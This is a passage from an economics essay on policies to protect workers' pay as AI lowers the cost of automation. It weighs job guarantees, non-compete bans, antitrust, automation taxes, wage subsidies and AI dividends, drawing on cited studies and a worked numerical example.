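Unemployment benefits are a weak way to raise b, since the large Austrian reforms described earlier barely changed the wages of people in work. They may help people who have already lost a job to hold out for a better one. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (2017) that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 per cent. But longer benefits lengthen unemployment, which can make workers less attractive to employers. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and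 Stefan Bender found that longer benefits in Germany slightly lowered pay in the next job.

A cash income that everyone receives doesn't enter the bargaining formula, because workers get it whether or not they agree to the wage. It could still help by letting people with no savings refuse a bad offer. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and co-authors gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month, and did not end up in better jobs. The money helped them, but not by raising their pay. A permanent income for everyone might do more, since three years is a short time to change careers.

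A job guarantee has a stronger effect on b because it offers a wage that workers can get only by leaving their employer. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied India's rural employment scheme in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023). A state government introduced a better payment system in randomly chosen areas first, which made the scheme's jobs a more reliable alternative. Poor households' earnings rose by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the gain came from work outside the scheme. As the monopsony model predicts, private employers paid more and also hired more people, especially where a few landowners held most of the land.

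The usual objection to a job guarantee is that public jobs draw people away from more useful private ones. This did not happen in rural India, but that result may not apply to American office workers. A guaranteed job at $15 an hour would do little for an analyst earning $40, and raising the guaranteed wage to $40 would attract most of the workforce.

### Making it easier to leave

A non-compete clause forbids workers from joining a rival for some time after they leave, so a ban should raise both ε and b. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr, 2022) found that after Oregon banned the clauses for hourly workers in 2008, hourly pay rose by 2 to 3 per cent on average and more people changed jobs. If all of the gain went to workers who had signed such clauses, their pay would have risen by 14 to 21 per cent, but the true figure is probably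 lower because other workers benefited too. Natarajan Balasubramanian and co-authors found that after Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015, job changes rose by 11 per cent and new recruits' pay by 4 per cent.

Employers reply that they will train people less if a rival can hire them away, and some evidence supports this. *Consider This* (Starr, 2019) found that workers received 14 per cent more training in states with average enforcement of noncompete agreements than they would with no enforcement. But they also earned about 4 per cent less, so the extra training did not make up for their weaker bargaining position.

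The United States has no national ban on noncompete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued one in April 2024, but federal judges blocked it that August. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025) reports that the commission voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the ban from the federal rulebook on 12 February 2026. The agency still brings individual cases, such as one against a pet cremation company.

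State law now decides whether most non-competes are valid. In March 2026 Washington became the seventh state with a comprehensive ban, after California, Minnesota, Montana, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wyoming, according to WorldatWork. The ban takes effect on 30 June 2027. Cooley's *What Employers Should Know About Washington's New Ban on Noncompete Agreements* (2026) notes that the ban voids existing agreements and covers some contracts that make workers repay a bonus if they leave.

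Two bills in Congress have sponsors from both parties. One, reintroduced in September 2026, would limit the clauses for most workers. The other would ban them for employees earning under $100,000 (McGreevy 2026, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*). Many of the professionals most exposed to AI earn more than that.

Merger control is the other main way competition law can help, but American authorities have long neglected it in labour markets. In *Antitrust-Plus*, Naidu and Posner (2020) searched a legal database and found 2,314 antitrust cases about product markets since 1960 but only 70 about labour markets.

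This neglect matters because concentration lowers pay more than it raises prices. Naidu and Posner (2021), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, point out that customers switch products far more readily than workers enter or leave a labour market. Suppose ten equal firms sell the same product and hire the same kind of worker. With a typical demand elasticity of 4.5, the standard formula puts their profit margin at about 2 per cent of the price, so an authority that looked only at prices would let them merge. But with a labour supply elasticity of 0.5 for the whole market, the same firms pay workers only 83 cents per dollar of marginal revenue product.

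Even so, Naidu and Posner argue that antitrust law cannot remove most monopsony power. If the typical worker is paid about 80 cents for each dollar of value they produce, and concentration accounts for only 5 cents of the loss, as Arnold's merger study suggests, eliminating concentration in every labor market would close roughly a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest comes from commutes, habits, friendships at work and ignorance of other jobs, and employers can legally benefit from these.

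In one model, wages depend on how often workers hear of new jobs compared with how often they lose the ones they have. When offers are frequent, employers have to pay close to the value workers add, however many employers there are. Non-competes and agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff make offers rarer, and courts can strike down both under antitrust law. If AI makes firms hire less, offers also become rarer, but courts have no agreement to strike down.

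Governments can also make it easier to change jobs by retraining people. Naidu and Posner give the example of a town with one meat-processing plant. If its workers know they can train for something else after losing their jobs, the plant has to pay them more now. Training more people to work at the plant could have the opposite effect, by making each worker easier to replace. AI makes it harder to choose useful training, because when it affects one job, it often affects similar jobs too.

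### Should governments tax automation?

An automation tax directly raises c, the cost of AI. In the running example, the firm employed 60 people at $16 an hour when AI cost $22. A $6 tax would raise the cost of AI to $28, and the firm would employ 90 people at $19. Workers would gain $225 an hour in rent and the government would collect $180, but the firm would lose $450. The net loss of $45 is output that the firm gives up because the tax makes AI look more expensive than it is. A $20 wage floor would help workers more without this waste, so the tax needs some other justification.

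*The AI Layoff Trap* argues that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces them, spending on its industry's products falls, but its rivals lose most of the sales.

Suppose ten firms pay workers $20 an hour and AI can do the same work for $6. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. Replacing one worker then saves the firm $14 an hour and costs the industry $7 in sales, but the firm loses only 70 cents of that. If the cost of fitting AI to a job is spread evenly across jobs from nothing to $20 an hour, each firm automates about 67 per cent of its jobs. The firms' combined profit would be highest if they automated only 35 per cent.

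Firms can't limit automation by agreement, because each one earns more by automating further, whatever the others do. A tax of $6.30 an hour on each automated job would solve this problem, because it charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

Falling wages reduce automation but do not eliminate the excess, because each firm bears only a tenth of the sales lost when it replaces a worker, however low the wage. If pay dropped to $12, replacing a worker would save the firm $6 and cost the industry $4.20 in sales. Each firm would automate 28 per cent of its jobs, although 9 per cent would be best for the firms jointly.

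Most other remedies also fail in this model. A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates, and a tax on profits takes the same share either way, so neither affects the firm's decision. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms help by replacing some of the lost spending, but neither removes the problem unless displaced workers recover all their income. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

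The model's weakest point is how it counts losses. In the basic version, firms produce as much after automating as before but sell it at a lower price. The calculation includes the revenue firms lose but not what customers gain from cheaper goods. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The problem shrinks if they spend some, and could shrink further if a central bank or government kept total spending steady. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be evidence for the model, but according to the paper, layoffs on the necessary scale have not happened.

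Balmaceda's model, described earlier, gives another reason to discourage automation. The US tax system may favour machines over workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, and equipment and software at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Narrowing that gap would make AI more expensive relative to labour, and the government would not have to decide which software counts as automation. A separate automation tax would require that decision, and firms could avoid the tax by moving work abroad.

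Job security rules raise the cost of replacing a worker. Estlund considers them, along with works councils, as ways to restore workers' leverage. But Naidu and Posner warn that employers may respond by hiring fewer people. That would make it even harder for young workers to find jobs.

### Who benefits from a wage subsidy?

The American earned income tax credit tops up the pay of low-income workers, especially those with children. It rewards work, so more people want jobs, and employers can fill them at lower wages.

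If the government had paid everyone at the firm in the running example a credit of $3 an hour before the firm had AI, the firm would have cut the wage from $20 to $18 and employed 110 people instead of 100. Workers would have received $21, keeping only $1 of the $3. Adding a $20 wage floor would have prevented the pay cut, so workers would have received $23 and the firm would have employed 130 of them. This is why Naidu and Posner warn against relying on the credit without a minimum wage.

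Jesse Rothstein's *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010) simulated how the earned income tax credit affects the whole low-wage labour market. With his preferred assumptions, each dollar spent on the credit raised workers' after-tax incomes by 73 cents. Employers captured the other 27 cents through lower wages, partly from workers who were not eligible for the credit. A negative income tax, which pays people most when they earn nothing, raised workers' incomes by $1.39 per dollar because it drew people out of work and employers had to pay more.

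Rothstein's result depends on how many people the credit brings into work, which economists dispute. If it brings in few, wages fall little. Andrew Leigh's *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?* (2010) estimated the effect on wages directly, and found that a 10 per cent more generous credit reduced high-school dropouts' wages by about 5 per cent. That seems too large, since a 10 per cent increase in a credit worth a fifth of someone's pay adds only 2 per cent of pay. Still, both studies suggest that some of the money reaches employers.

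Subsidising the employer instead could in principle undo monopsony. In the example without AI, the firm would need a subsidy of $15 an hour per worker to hire the competitive number of workers, 150, at $25 an hour. The subsidy would cost $2,250 an hour, and the firm would keep $1,875 of that unless the government taxed it back. A $25 wage floor would have the same effect on pay and jobs at no public cost. To set the subsidy, the government would also have to know how much monopsony power each firm had, which Naidu and Posner regard as impractical. A subsidy is more useful once AI has reduced the value of people's work below the pay they need, because a wage floor cannot help them then.

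### Sharing the gains from AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask how much tax it would take to compensate the workers AI can replace. In their model, people build the AI, so the builders' pay rises as it improves. Replaceable workers, such as routine coders and customer service staff, can earn no more than the price of the AI that competes with them, and this price falls.

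The simplest case has equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers, who both earn $20 when AI first becomes competitive. The table applies the model's formulas to this case. It compares a tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers' income at $20 with a tax that gives them half of all income, their initial share.

| AI productivity, compared with the start | Replaceable workers' pay | Builders' pay | Tax to keep incomes at $20 | Tax to share income equally |
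|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $10 | $40 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | $5 | $80 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | $2 | $200 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax needed to keep incomes at $20 rises to a peak and then falls, because builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the shortfall. As AI improves, protecting people from a loss therefore eventually becomes easier, but giving them an equal share of the gains requires a tax that keeps rising.

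Retraining replaceable workers as builders would not narrow the pay gap in this model. More builders would lower builders' pay, but AI would also get cheaper and lower the pay of everyone it competes with. Workers who retrained would still be much better off.

If a single company supplied all the AI, it would charge more and sell less than competing companies would. Replaceable workers' pay would fall by less, and the company would make a profit that the government could tax. But in the case above, that profit would not cover replaceable workers' losses until AI was about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first used it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the builders. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would leave more income to share, because the company would stop restricting the use of AI.

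The model makes redistribution look easier than it is. In it, nobody works less or moves abroad because of the tax, and everyone AI displaces finds other work. In practice, owners of chips, data centres and land may gain more than engineers do, and Jackson and Kanik say the tax should cover income from these assets too. Their advice also conflicts with *The AI Layoff Trap*. Jackson and Kanik's model has no excess automation when AI suppliers compete, so a tax on using AI would only reduce output. The two papers disagree mainly about whether displaced workers' spending is lost or moves elsewhere.

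Governments could also own part of the AI industry and pay out the profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A dividend of that size can't replace a salary and barely affects anyone's position in a pay negotiation. A fund that owned AI companies would grow if they did, but if Jackson and Kanik are right about profits, it might have little to pay out when workers first lose income.

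### What still works as AI gets cheaper?

In the running example, nobody will work for less than $10 an hour. The table shows what happens to the firm as AI gets cheaper, under one policy at a time.

| Policy | AI at $22 | AI at $15 | AI at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 workers on $16 | 25 on $12.50 | None |
| No monopsony power | 120 on $22 | 50 on $15 | None |
| $6 automation tax | 90 on $19 | 55 on $15.50 | 20 on $12 |
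| $3 wage subsidy, included in pay | 75 on $17.50 | 40 on $14 | 5 on $10.50 |
| $20 job guarantee | 100 on $20 | 100 on $20, all in public jobs | 100 on $20, all in public jobs |

Policies that increase competition between employers raise pay the most while AI costs $22. They can't raise it above the cost of AI, and they have no effect once that cost falls to $8. Naidu and Posner's remedies address the gap between the value workers add and what they earn, but at $8 the problem is that workers add too little value.

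An automation tax can keep people employed for longer, but only if it keeps rising as AI gets cheaper. A $6 tax preserved 90 jobs when AI cost $22, but it would take a $20 tax to preserve them with AI at $8. The firm would give up cheap production at a loss of about $2,585 an hour, which is enough to pay all 90 workers $28 an hour to stay at home. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* would not rise in this way, because it depends on how much displaced workers cut their spending, and that amount shrinks as their wages fall.

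A wage subsidy could also preserve the jobs if it grew, but the government would then be paying for work that AI could do for less. It makes more sense to subsidise or guarantee jobs that people want humans to do, such as caring for the old. For other work, giving people cash supports their incomes just as well and leaves them free to use their time as they like.

Cash and public dividends do not depend on what a worker is worth to an employer, so they still work when AI costs $8 or nothing. By then, AI should also have made the economy richer, which would make them easier to fund. But the money has to come from something the government can tax. A country whose firms rent AI from abroad could lose wages while much of the profit went to another country. It would then have to tax the firms that use AI, or their customers, instead of the companies that make it.
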